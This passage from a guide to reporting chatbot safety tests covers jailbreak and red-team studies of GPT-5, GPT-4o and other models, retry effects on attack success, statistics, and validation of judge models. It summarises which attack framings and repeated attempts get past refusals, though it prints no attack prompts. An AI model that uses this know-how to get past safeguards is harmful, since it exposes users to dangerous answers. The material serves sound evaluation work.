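|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 29 | 2.26 | 81.95 |
| Basic | 57 | 81 | 43.27 | 52.37 |
| Hardened | 55 | 97 | 55.40 | 94.40 |

An editor could take a different headline from each row of this table. In the first, GPT-5 scores 11 and is, in SPLX's words, "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box". In the second, a basic prompt raises its score to 57. In the third, GPT-4o beats it by 42 points, compared with 18 when neither has a prompt. GPT-4o is ahead overall in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the prompt. In the security category, the gap shrinks from 80 points to 9 once both models have the basic prompt, mainly because GPT-5 improves but also because GPT-4o gets worse. SPLX doesn't explain why a safety prompt would lower GPT-4o's security score.

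The first row is also partly unfair to both models. One of SPLX's categories, business alignment, covers behavior such as refusing tasks outside the company's field and not promoting competitors. A model with no system prompt has no information about which company it is meant to serve. GPT-5 scored 1.74 in this category and GPT-4o scored 0, which contributed to a low overall score that readers would probably take as a measure of danger.

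The second row is also ambiguous. SPLX calls the basic prompt "a minimal, generic safety instruction layer" in its method and "OpenAI's internal prompt layer" in its discussion. If the prompt is generic, the results apply to a business that wrote its own short prompt. If it is OpenAI's, they are closer to results for ChatGPT, though still without the app's other safeguards. SPLX doesn't print the prompt. It also doesn't name the endpoint, snapshot or reasoning setting, so readers can't tell which GPT-5 model it tested.

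Later accounts left out some of the remaining context. The United Nations University (UNU) reported that GPT-5 without safety layers "failed 89% of security tests". The 89% is 100 minus the overall score of 11, which includes other categories, and SPLX's security score was much lower. The same article called the basic prompt "standard ChatGPT safety". A separate UNU summary, *Findings from SPLX and NeuralTrust testing following the August 2025 GPT-5 release*, used the hardened row instead and gave 97% against 55%, so readers of the two pages would get quite different ideas of the same test.

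### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's comparison

In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, compared the same two models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, on 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. The details here come from press accounts. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 (53%) and 52 from GPT-4o (43%). GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

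Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* reports OpenAI's reply that CCDH had accessed GPT-5 through the API, not ChatGPT, which supposedly has more guardrails, and that the study didn't reflect OpenAI's early October improvements. But MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) describes CCDH's statement as being about GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT". Readers of this coverage can't tell whether a ChatGPT user would have received the 63 harmful answers.

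If OpenAI is right about the route, the finding still matters to anyone who uses an app that another company built on the API, but it doesn't support Landymore's opening claim that the "latest upgrade to ChatGPT" is worse than its predecessor. OpenAI's reply is also incomplete, because Landymore quotes no result for the same 120 prompts in the app. The company's later figures show large changes between August and October, which supports its point about the date. They don't settle the point about the route, and they don't include GPT-4o.

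The 11-answer difference is also small enough to be due to chance, which can't plausibly explain the difference between 99% and 9%. If the answers were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 9-point gap would be about −3 to 22 points, although a prompt-by-prompt comparison might narrow it.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, later tested both models through the chat app and the API. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. In the chat app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. GPT-5 also did better through the API. These results make it less likely that the API alone explains why GPT-5 did worse in CCDH's test, but they don't refute CCDH, which asked about different harms and may have used different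 model versions.

### What an API test shows about the app

Apps are sometimes less safe than APIs, so an API test doesn't always give a worst case. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and referred users to outside help 40 times less often, but GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app. Steel and colleagues' attacks on Gemini succeeded 62% of the time through the API and 67% in the app. Their attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 62% of the time through the API and 38% in the app, but the app served different models, so they couldn't say whether its safeguards explained the lower rate.

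Testers can't reliably reproduce the app's behavior through the API. Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to the app and the API within seconds of each other, using fresh sessions. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and changing the system prompt, sampling and reasoning settings didn't reliably close the gap. The questions covered general ability, bias and flattery, so the figure shouldn't be applied to refusals.

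OpenAI offers API models meant to match the app, including gpt-5-chat-latest, and Kirgis and colleagues used these. But their names are aliases, so the model behind a name can change, and the behaviour under one alias reversed between tests two months apart. A tester may have to choose between the model closest to the app and one that others can retest.

A harmful answer from an API shows that the model can produce it with those settings, but not that the public can get it from the app. A tester can often check this with little extra work by sending the successful prompts to the app on the same day, which would take six more requests in the invented example.

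### A model entry for the invented test

Suppose the tester used the consumer app of a product called ExampleChat. The entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and access surface | ExampleChat, web app, free plan |
| Model | "Example 2" in the menu; same label after all 20 answers |
| Snapshot | Not shown |
| Date and time | 14 May 2026, 19:10–20:25 UTC, two days after launch |
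| Reasoning mode | "Automatic"; level for each answer not shown |
| System prompt | Developer's own, not shown; no custom instructions |
| Tools | Web search on by default; 3 answers showed a search |
| Harness | Pasted by hand; new chat for each request; no retries |
| Safeguards | App defaults; a notice replaced the answer 4 times; no visible block otherwise |
| Account | New, UK, stated age 34, memory off |

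A reporter needs only one sentence from this entry for the news story: "On 14 May, the free web version of ExampleChat gave harmful answers to 6 of our 20 requests." If the tester had used the API, the reporter would have to name the API and the system prompt, and couldn't use the result to describe what ExampleChat tells its users.

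## Stating the sampling settings and the number of attempts

Even with a complete model entry for ExampleChat, another tester who sent the same 20 requests an hour later might not get 6 harmful answers. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the count also depends on the settings that control this randomness and on how many times the tester sent each request.

### Why one prompt can get different answers

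A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. An early draw can determine whether the model refuses, because an answer that opens with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal.

Temperature changes the odds in that draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of opening with a refusal and a 10% chance of opening with help. At a temperature of 1, the odds don't change. At 0.5, the software squares both numbers, and the chance of help falls to about 1% (0.01 out of 0.82). At 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory this model always refuses. Other settings, such as top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before the draw.

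Answers can vary even at temperature 0. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) always selected the most likely token, but only 12–58% of answers were identical in repeat runs, and the grader's verdict changed in 1.0–4.3% of cases. Servers process requests in batches, and a different batch can change rounding errors enough to alter the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Commercial models vary too. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked GPT-5.1 Chat to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim. At temperature 0, the model refused in 6 of 20 identical runs in November 2025 and in 3 of 20 in February 2026, a drop that could easily be chance.

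Reasoning models add another source of variation, because the reasoning they write before answering is also sampled. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) scored the harmfulness of repeated answers from 0 to 1. For a small DeepSeek model, the standard deviation between answers to the same prompt averaged 0.21, and 0.11 when the answers all continued from the same reasoning. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that higher reasoning effort will make refusals more consistent.

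Testers who use an API can copy the temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and maximum answer length from their code. Apps rarely show any of these except perhaps a reasoning mode, and some APIs fix the temperature. The report should distinguish "set to 0.7" from "fixed by the provider", "left at the default" and "not shown". If the provider documents its default, the tester can add the value. For example, the documented default temperature in Ollama, a program for running downloaded models, is 0.8.

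The default temperature is usually a better choice than 0 for claims about what the public gets. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) left nine commercial models at their providers' defaults for this reason. A tester who can't see the settings can still measure how much the answers vary by sending each prompt several times.

### How much refusals vary between runs

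*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports the most detailed measurement, a test of four small open models on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A grader marked each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts got more than one kind of mark. The average was 7.8% with the temperature held at 0 and 19.4% with it held at 1.0. Some of this variation came from the grader, which occasionally gave different marks to identical answers.

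Many of the changes were between a refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of prompts with mixed results fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Stability also varied by type of request, with 89% of 112 copyright requests falling below Larsen's threshold, compared with none of 15 self-harm requests. An average over all types could therefore misrepresent any one of them.

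Larsen also asked how many answers per prompt a tester needs. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority mark for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Using three answers raised the match at temperature 1.0 to 94.8%. But the majority is a lenient standard for a safety test. A prompt that draws harmful answers in 8 of 20 runs and refusals in the other 12 would count as a refusal, although someone who asked a few times would probably get a harmful answer.

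These models are much smaller than the ones behind the main chatbots, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. Scarso and colleagues did test a commercial model, but their refusal results cover only one prompt. Neither study can supply a correction factor for a test of ExampleChat, but both are good reasons to distrust a single answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that a single answer can only give a failure rate of 0 or 1 for its prompt.

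### Four counts to keep apart

"We ran 200 tests" could mean 200 different requests, or 10 requests sent 20 times each. A report should give four counts:

- Distinct prompts, meaning the number of different requests the tester sent.
- Samples per prompt, meaning the number of answers the tester planned to collect for each one.
- Retries, meaning extra attempts after a refusal or an error, including any that the harness made automatically. Unlike samples, their number depends on the results.
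- Conversations that the tester abandoned or left out of the rate, with the reason.

The last count can change the headline rate. In the invented test, a notice replaced ExampleChat's answer four times. If the tester counts those as refusals, the rate is 6 of 20, or 30%. If the tester drops them as "no response", it is 6 of 16, or 37.5%. A safeguard test should normally keep them, since the user got nothing harmful. Scarso and colleagues left GPT-5.1 Chat's refusals out of its average credibility score, which rests on 14 of the 20 November runs. They disclose this and say that the exclusion slightly understates the model's reluctance. Jordan avoided the problem by dropping no trials and counting every unclear or missing verdict as non-compliance.

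If a tester keeps the prompts that worked once in trial runs, some of them worked by luck, and counting that first success inflates the success rate. Jordan used trial runs to choose the prompts, then collected new answers for the results. An outside tester can do the same, although the new rate describes only the chosen prompts.

### How retries change a rate

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 5% chance per attempt, 20 attempts give 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

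| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | >99% | >99% |

Two testers could therefore examine the same chatbot and report "5% of answers were harmful" and "64% of prompts got a harmful answer". Both could be right, because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of prompts.

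Retries also show the difference between the two chatbots that both scored 6 out of 20 in a single pass. After 20 attempts at each request, a chatbot that always complies with the same six requests still scores 6, while one that complies with every request three times in ten would almost certainly have complied with all 20 requests at least once. So if a tester puts the average rate from a single pass into the formula to predict the effect of retries, the prediction will be too high unless every prompt has the same chance of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by treating the chance of success as unknown and letting it differ between prompts.

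In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, without any trick or rewording. With one answer per request, their strictest grader found no harmful answers. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one harmful answer for 25 of the 50 requests (50%), though an informal human check put the figure at about 42%. The single-answer result of 0%, though accurate, would badly mislead a reader who wanted to know what a persistent user could get.

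A retry in the same conversation is a different test from a retry in a new one, because the model can see its earlier refusal. Jordan asked models for hedged but negative opinions about institutions, sometimes after they had refused a more extreme version of the same request. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the more extreme request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The formula doesn't work when attempts affect each other, so testers should say whether each retry began a new conversation.

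Testers should also report the maximum number of attempts and the rule for stopping, because these can change which attack looks stronger. On another small model, Nguyen and colleagues found that rewriting the request succeeded for 64% of prompts, compared with 32% for a science-fiction scenario. When they allowed each method at most five answers per prompt, rewriting succeeded for 16% and the scenario for 66%. The number of answers may not explain the whole reversal, because rewriting also went from five separate starting points to one.

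The best report gives the success rate after different numbers of attempts, for example 1, 5 and 20. If there is room for only one figure, it should be for the number of attempts the tester expects the user they have in mind to make. The Canadian post from the AAIMES Network also distinguishes a single trial from a user who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways.

### The range around 6 of 20

The invented tester sent each prompt once, so the rate is simply 6 out of 20. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit this result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small tests:

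(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed rate (0.3), *n* is the number of independent answers (20), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 15% to 52%, so the tester can't tell whether the chatbot gives in to one such request in seven or to half of them. The simpler textbook formula, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), works badly for small samples. If there were no failures at all, it would give a range from 0% to 0%, but 20 refusals can't prove that the chatbot never fails.

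If a chatbot refuses all 20 requests, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 14%, found by solving (1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05 for *p*. A chatbot that fails 14% of the time would still pass all 20 requests in about one test in 20. The same bound would apply to GPT-5's 20 refusals in NBC News's test if those requests were independent. For *n* answers without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so a tester needs about 300 such answers to bring it down to 1%.

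These ranges account only for chance, not for hand-picked prompts or grading mistakes.

### Why ten answers to one prompt are not ten tests

Suppose the tester now sends 25 prompts ten times each and gets 75 harmful answers out of 250. The rate is still 30%, and the Wilson formula with *n* = 250 gives a range of about 25% to 36%. That range is too narrow for a claim about harmful requests in general. Answers to the same prompt tend to agree, so when a chatbot has refused a request nine times, a tenth refusal adds little information.

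Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per prompt and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the outcomes for one prompt are. *ρ* is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes for different prompts, and 1 if every repeat of a prompt has the same outcome. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 250 answers then provide as much information as about 45 independent ones (250 / 5.5), and the range widens to about 19% to 44%.

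The value of 0.5 is only an example. For the chatbot that always gives in to the same requests, *ρ* is 1, so 250 answers to 25 prompts have an effective sample size of 25. For the one that gives in to each request three times in ten, *ρ* is 0, so the effective sample size is 250.

More repeats can't fully make up for a shortage of prompts. With 25 prompts and *ρ* = 0.5, even unlimited repeats would give the tester no more information than 50 independent answers. Jordan reports the same pattern in the commercial models, where precision depended more on the number of requests than on the ten repeats of each. A tester who wants a failure rate and has time for 100 answers should therefore send 50 prompts twice each (equivalent to about 67 independent answers if *ρ* is 0.5) rather than 10 prompts ten times each (about 18). Two answers per prompt also give the developer some idea of whether the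 failures are consistent.

Testers can average the repeated results for each prompt and calculate the confidence interval from those averages, without estimating *ρ*. *scBench* (2026), a test of AI models on biological data analysis, did this with 394 tasks, running each three times.

### These prompts or prompts like them

Whether the tester needs this correction depends on what the rate is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from its performance on all the similar questions that could have been in the set (generalized accuracy).

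The chatbot that always fails on the same six of 20 requests has a failure rate of exactly 30% on those requests, and repeating them would confirm it. Its failure rate on similar requests could still be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, because another 20 might include more or fewer that it fails on. A claim about harmful requests in general therefore needs the wider range and a reason to think that the 20 are typical.

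Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three public benchmarks. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmarks' fixed questions but not on similar ones. A tester who ranks chatbots could likewise get a reliable ranking on the published prompts that might not hold on another set of prompts.

The report recommends a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to one question. It can give narrower ranges than simple averaging, but it relies on more assumptions. It also shows differences that an average hides. On two reasoning tasks where the models averaged roughly 83%, repeated answers to the same question varied less on the table task than on the logic task, but scores varied more between questions. This analysis concerns correct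 answers rather than refusals, but the arithmetic is the same. For 20 prompts, averaging by prompt is probably enough.

### Token budgets

Some outside tests give a model tools and let it work through a long task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. The number of attempts measures only part of the effort in these tests, because one attempt can use a few thousand tokens or many millions.

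Working with the security company Irregular, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt (*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). Many attackers could afford a 50-million-token limit, since the average run cost around $10. On longer simulated attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

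Larger budgets don't help on every task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that every model it tested on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. AISI says a score that is still rising when the test stops is a lower bound on what the model can do.

The finding concerns ability, so it affects claims that a model "could not" carry out an attack. Testers who make such claims should report the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, and how many runs reached a limit. When they compare models, they should give each model the same budgets, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends. The finding doesn't show that a chatbot will comply with a harmful request if it gets more tokens. Someone who pastes 20 requests into a chat app can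 write "one message per conversation".

### What a claim of possibility can omit

A tester who claims only that ExampleChat can give a harmful answer doesn't need to report a failure rate, confidence interval or design effect. They can also omit the number of prompts, samples per prompt and excluded conversations, because a single harmful answer supports the claim whatever those numbers are.

The number of attempts is also optional but often worth including, since readers may otherwise assume the answer came on the first try. If the number is large, the tester should explain what it means for a persistent user. If a prompt's true success rate is 1 in 300, a script that sends it 1,000 times has about a 96% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. OpenAI's playbook similarly asks evaluators to consider the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can still matter if repeated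 attempts are cheap.

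## Showing that the grading agrees with human judgment

A test with a good sample and full settings can still produce a wrong number if the grader makes mistakes. In the ExampleChat test, readers need some evidence that people who read the 20 answers would have marked roughly the same 6 as the second AI model.

### Three kinds of grader and their usual mistakes

A keyword rule searches each answer for stock refusals such as "I can't help with that" and counts any answer without one as harmful. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model told parents to keep detergent away from their children, but the rule found no refusal phrase and counted the warning as a successful attack.

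The rule makes the opposite mistake when an answer opens with "Sorry" and then gives the instructions anyway. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes in ten languages. In several, including Malay and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then partial harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid direct refusals, so a list of blunt phrases would probably miss their refusals.

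A judge model reads a request and an answer and decides whether the answer fulfils the request. It can wrongly accept an answer that only shares the request's topic. Davis and colleagues asked a model how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without detection. The answer began "Certainly" but then explained how to investigate a hacked wallet, and the judge marked it as a success. Judges also miss harmful answers when the style changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that restyling answers could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

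The choice of judge can affect the result more than anything else in the test. Davis and colleagues measured a success rate of 6% for one attack with one judge and 88% with another, using the same judging instructions. The judges were small models, and each also guided its own run of the attack, so part of the gap may come from differences between the runs rather than from the grading.

People can usually tell a warning from harmful instructions, but they need a rubric (a written rule for what counts as harmful), and rubrics differ. The research organisation FAR.AI tested several companies' safeguards in July 2026. Its report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), counts an answer as harmful only if it gives specific, actionable guidance towards the original goal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also counts instructions that wouldn't work and partial compliance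 with heavy caveats. *A Theory-Grounded Red-Teaming Benchmark (GPT-5 vs Claude Opus 4.1)* (Jay, 2025) lists as a failure an answer that hinted at vague methods without naming any compounds. FAR.AI's labellers would probably have called that answer harmless, and the disagreement would come from the rubrics, not from a grading mistake.

The StrongREJECT benchmark introduced a rubric in 2024 to catch answers that only look compliant. It scores how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused. A judge can still score answers wrongly with this rubric. When Davis and colleagues used it with their three small judges, plain refusals averaged about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

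### Checking a judge against people

The tester should write the rubric before seeing any results and specify how to grade the awkward cases: a disclaimer followed by instructions, a harmful answer to a different question, a vague answer, and a confident answer that is wrong. A short trial helps, such as the one in which FAR.AI's five labellers all marked the same 10 answers, discussed their differences and revised the instructions. If the rubric changes later, the tester should disclose it, as *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) does for a line added after the first round of labelling.

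Next, the tester draws a random sample from all the answers, including those the judge marked as harmless. People who read only the flagged answers can find false alarms but not the harmful answers the judge missed.

Two people then label the sample without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, reports that human reviewers agreed with more than 87% of a judge's labels. But the reviewers could apparently see those labels, and accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at it independently.

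Finally, the tester publishes the full comparison, because totals can hide almost any amount of disagreement. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that people found 136 of 300 answers unsafe and the judge found 150, and calls these results closely consistent. But with those totals, people and the judge could have agreed on anywhere from 5% of answers, if the two unsafe sets didn't overlap, to 95%, if the judge flagged all of the people's 136 and 14 more.

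The International Network recommends this kind of validation. The Canadian AAIMES Network post asks evaluators to report the judge's model version and prompt, the rubric given to human graders, and the extent of human checking.

### A worked example

Suppose the tester returns to ExampleChat with 2,000 different requests and sends each one once. A judge model marks 600 of the answers (30%) as harmful. Two people label a random sample of 100 answers and settle their disagreements by discussion.

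| | People: harmful | People: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Judge: not harmful | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The judge and the people agree on 18 + 68 = 86 of the 100 answers, so agreement is 86%. Much of that agreement could arise by chance because most answers are harmless. If the judge marked a random 30% of answers harmful and the people marked a random 20%, they would both mark 6% harmful (0.3 × 0.2) and 56% not harmful (0.7 × 0.8), so they would agree on 62% of answers.

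Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement goes beyond chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

(0.86 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.63

Graders agree more often by chance as harmful answers get rarer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports how judges graded the same answers in six languages. On whether the model had refused, one judge gave matching verdicts 99.89% of the time, yet its chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.00. Nearly all its verdicts were "no", so they would have matched about as often by chance. In such a case, neither the high raw agreement nor the low kappa shows whether the judge is good.

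Neither agreement nor kappa shows the direction of the mistakes, so the tester needs two more figures. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, here 18 of 20, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes, here 68 of 80, or 0.85. The judge flagged 12 harmless answers and missed 2 harmful ones, so it put the rate of harmful answers 10 percentage points above the human graders' figure. With seven mistakes in each direction, agreement would still be 86%, but the two rates would match.

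The judge's 30% is a mixture of real failures and false alarms. If 20% of answers are harmful, the judge catches 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% and wrongly adds 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%. To get from the judge's rate back to the human rate, the tester reverses this calculation:

(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it works for medical screening tests as well as for judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models and gives a confidence interval that also allows for errors in the sensitivity and specificity.

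The correction can change a test's conclusion. If the same judge later marks 24% of an updated ExampleChat's answers as harmful, the corrected rate is 12%. If it marks 15%, the corrected rate is zero, because a judge with a specificity of 0.85 would mark that many even if every answer were harmless. This assumes that the judge makes mistakes as often on the new answers as on the old ones, which might not be true if the chatbot's style changes.

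### What the correction can't do

The corrected estimate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 30%. If the tester used only the people's labels, 20 harmful answers out of 100 would give a Wilson interval of about 13% to 29%. In this example, using this formula to add the judge's other 1,900 verdicts made the estimate slightly less precise.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Hand grading again gave a more precise estimate than any of the judges for the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, a judge did better than hand grading alone. Neither benchmark was about harmful answers.

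When the sample is random and comes from the same test, the tester can use a different calculation. People confirmed 18 of the 30 flagged answers (60%) and found 2 harmful answers among the 70 the judge had passed (about 3%). Applying these rates to the full 2,000 answers gives 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.029, which is again 20%, with a narrower range of about 14% to 26%. Lee and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes biased if the tester reuses these rates on a test with a different failure rate.

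This calculation also works if the tester chooses equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers to label, but the correction formula doesn't. With 50 of each, the same judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.71, and the formula would turn its 30% into about 1%. Testers should therefore say how they drew the sample.

Comparisons between chatbots need extra care because a judge may grade one chatbot's answers more accurately than another's. Suppose 20% of each chatbot's answers are harmful and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. If its specificity is 0.85 for the first chatbot and 0.95 for the second, it will report that 30% of the first's answers are harmful and 22% of the second's. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two common judges on 5.27 million answers and found biases of up to 24% between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge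 Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to say whether they checked the judge separately for each model. Anyone who publishes a ranking should have a table like the one above for every chatbot in it.

### How well judges did in recent studies

FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini as its judge and had it score each answer for compliance, relevance and the presence of expected harmful details. An answer counted as harmful only if it passed all three thresholds. Human labellers marked 600 answers from four models. A second person also marked a fifth of them, and the kappa between the two people was 0.80. After a further check of the disputed answers, the judge agreed with the human labels on 89% of the 600 answers. It wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless answers (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 harmful ones (23.6%).

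A judge that misses harmful answers more often than it flags harmless ones will probably make the tested models look safer than they are. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's refusals) universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a subject area. If the judge missed 24% of harmful answers, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and would no longer count as universal. The miss rate in the full test could be quite different, because two-thirds of the sample was balanced between flagged and unflagged answers. The sample also contained no harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so it can't show whether the judge would catch harmful answers from those models.

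*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. Its 6,642 human labels cover answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On 2,746 of these answers, half harmful and half harmless, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. When the attacker simply asked, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on one model's answers to 58% on another's. Adding judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them were wrong about the same answer.

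These were unusually hard cases, though. A StrongREJECT judge had already flagged every answer in the set, so most of the obvious refusals were gone. The result is good evidence that judges struggle with doubtful answers, but it doesn't show that they would be right only half the time on an ordinary test. The paper also contradicts itself on how many answers were harmful. It gives the number as 1,437 and calls this 78% of the total, but 1,437 is 22% of the total.

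Davis and colleagues compared graders on existing sets of human-labelled answers using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a grader catches most harmful answers and raises few false alarms. On a set where 45% of answers were harmful, three small judge models asked a plain yes-or-no question scored between 0.03 and 0.65, while a keyword rule scored 0.74. A judge model is therefore not always better than a crude rule. Their own method, in which a model guesses the request from the answer alone, scored between 0.54 and 0.79. It rarely flagged refusals but missed many harmful answers, and Davis and colleagues warn against using it alone to certify a model as safe.

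The studies used different judges, rubrics and mixes of answers, so a tester can't reuse an accuracy figure from any of them. If a judge was validated in earlier research, that is weak evidence that it will accurately grade a new chatbot's answers under a new attack.

Retries make even a good judge less reliable, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose ExampleChat refuses the same request 20 times and the judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 37% (1 − 0.977^20). A tester who counts a prompt as broken if any of 20 attempts succeeds should have a person read every flagged answer.

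### When people disagree too

Human labels may be an unreliable standard, and a judge that matches people nine times in ten may be as good as another person. *DoubtProbe* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Three experts labelled 400 answers to mostly harmless requests. The best judge's agreement with their majority label was 0.896, compared with 0.904 among the experts themselves.

Vij and colleagues found that annotators also sometimes changed their judgment when they saw the same prompt again. Reviewers at FAR.AI relabelled the 84 answers where the judge and the first human label differed, without seeing either verdict, and reversed 18 of the human labels. Five GPT-5.5 answers changed from harmful to harmless, which left that model with no confirmed failures in the sample.

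The recheck was worthwhile, but it covered only disputed answers, so it could only raise the agreement figure, which went from 86% to 89%. Mistakes that the judge and the labeller had both made stayed in the data. A tester who rechecks disputed answers should also recheck some of the answers they agreed on.

When human graders disagree, testers should report more detail, because the disagreement shows how much of the result depends on the rubric. Suppose the two people in the worked example initially disagreed on 8 of the 100 answers. Both called 16 answers harmful, and each called 4 others harmful that the other did not. Their agreement is 92% and their kappa is 0.75, compared with 0.63 between the judge and the final labels. The tester can report both kappas, explain how the pair settled the 8 cases, and add that the failure rate is 16% if both people must call an answer harmful and 24%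 if one is enough. The judge's failure rate of 30% is above both figures, so human disagreement doesn't explain it.

Agreement also can't make up for missing expertise. FAR.AI's labellers were experienced at attacking models but weren't weapons specialists, so they judged whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to check, not whether it was correct. Outside testers can do the same, or ask a specialist to read a few of the worst answers, as NBC News did with 10.

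### How small a sample is still useful

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* suggests checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. That is enough to find serious problems but not to measure a judge's accuracy precisely. In the worked example, the 95% interval for specificity is about 76% to 91%. The interval for sensitivity is wider, about 70% to 97%, because only 20 of the 100 answers were harmful. If a chatbot fails 2% of the time, a random sample of 100 will contain about two harmful answers, which is too few to estimate how many the judge misses. The tester can label extra flagged answers and weight them as described above, but finding missed failures still means reading many answers that the judge passed.

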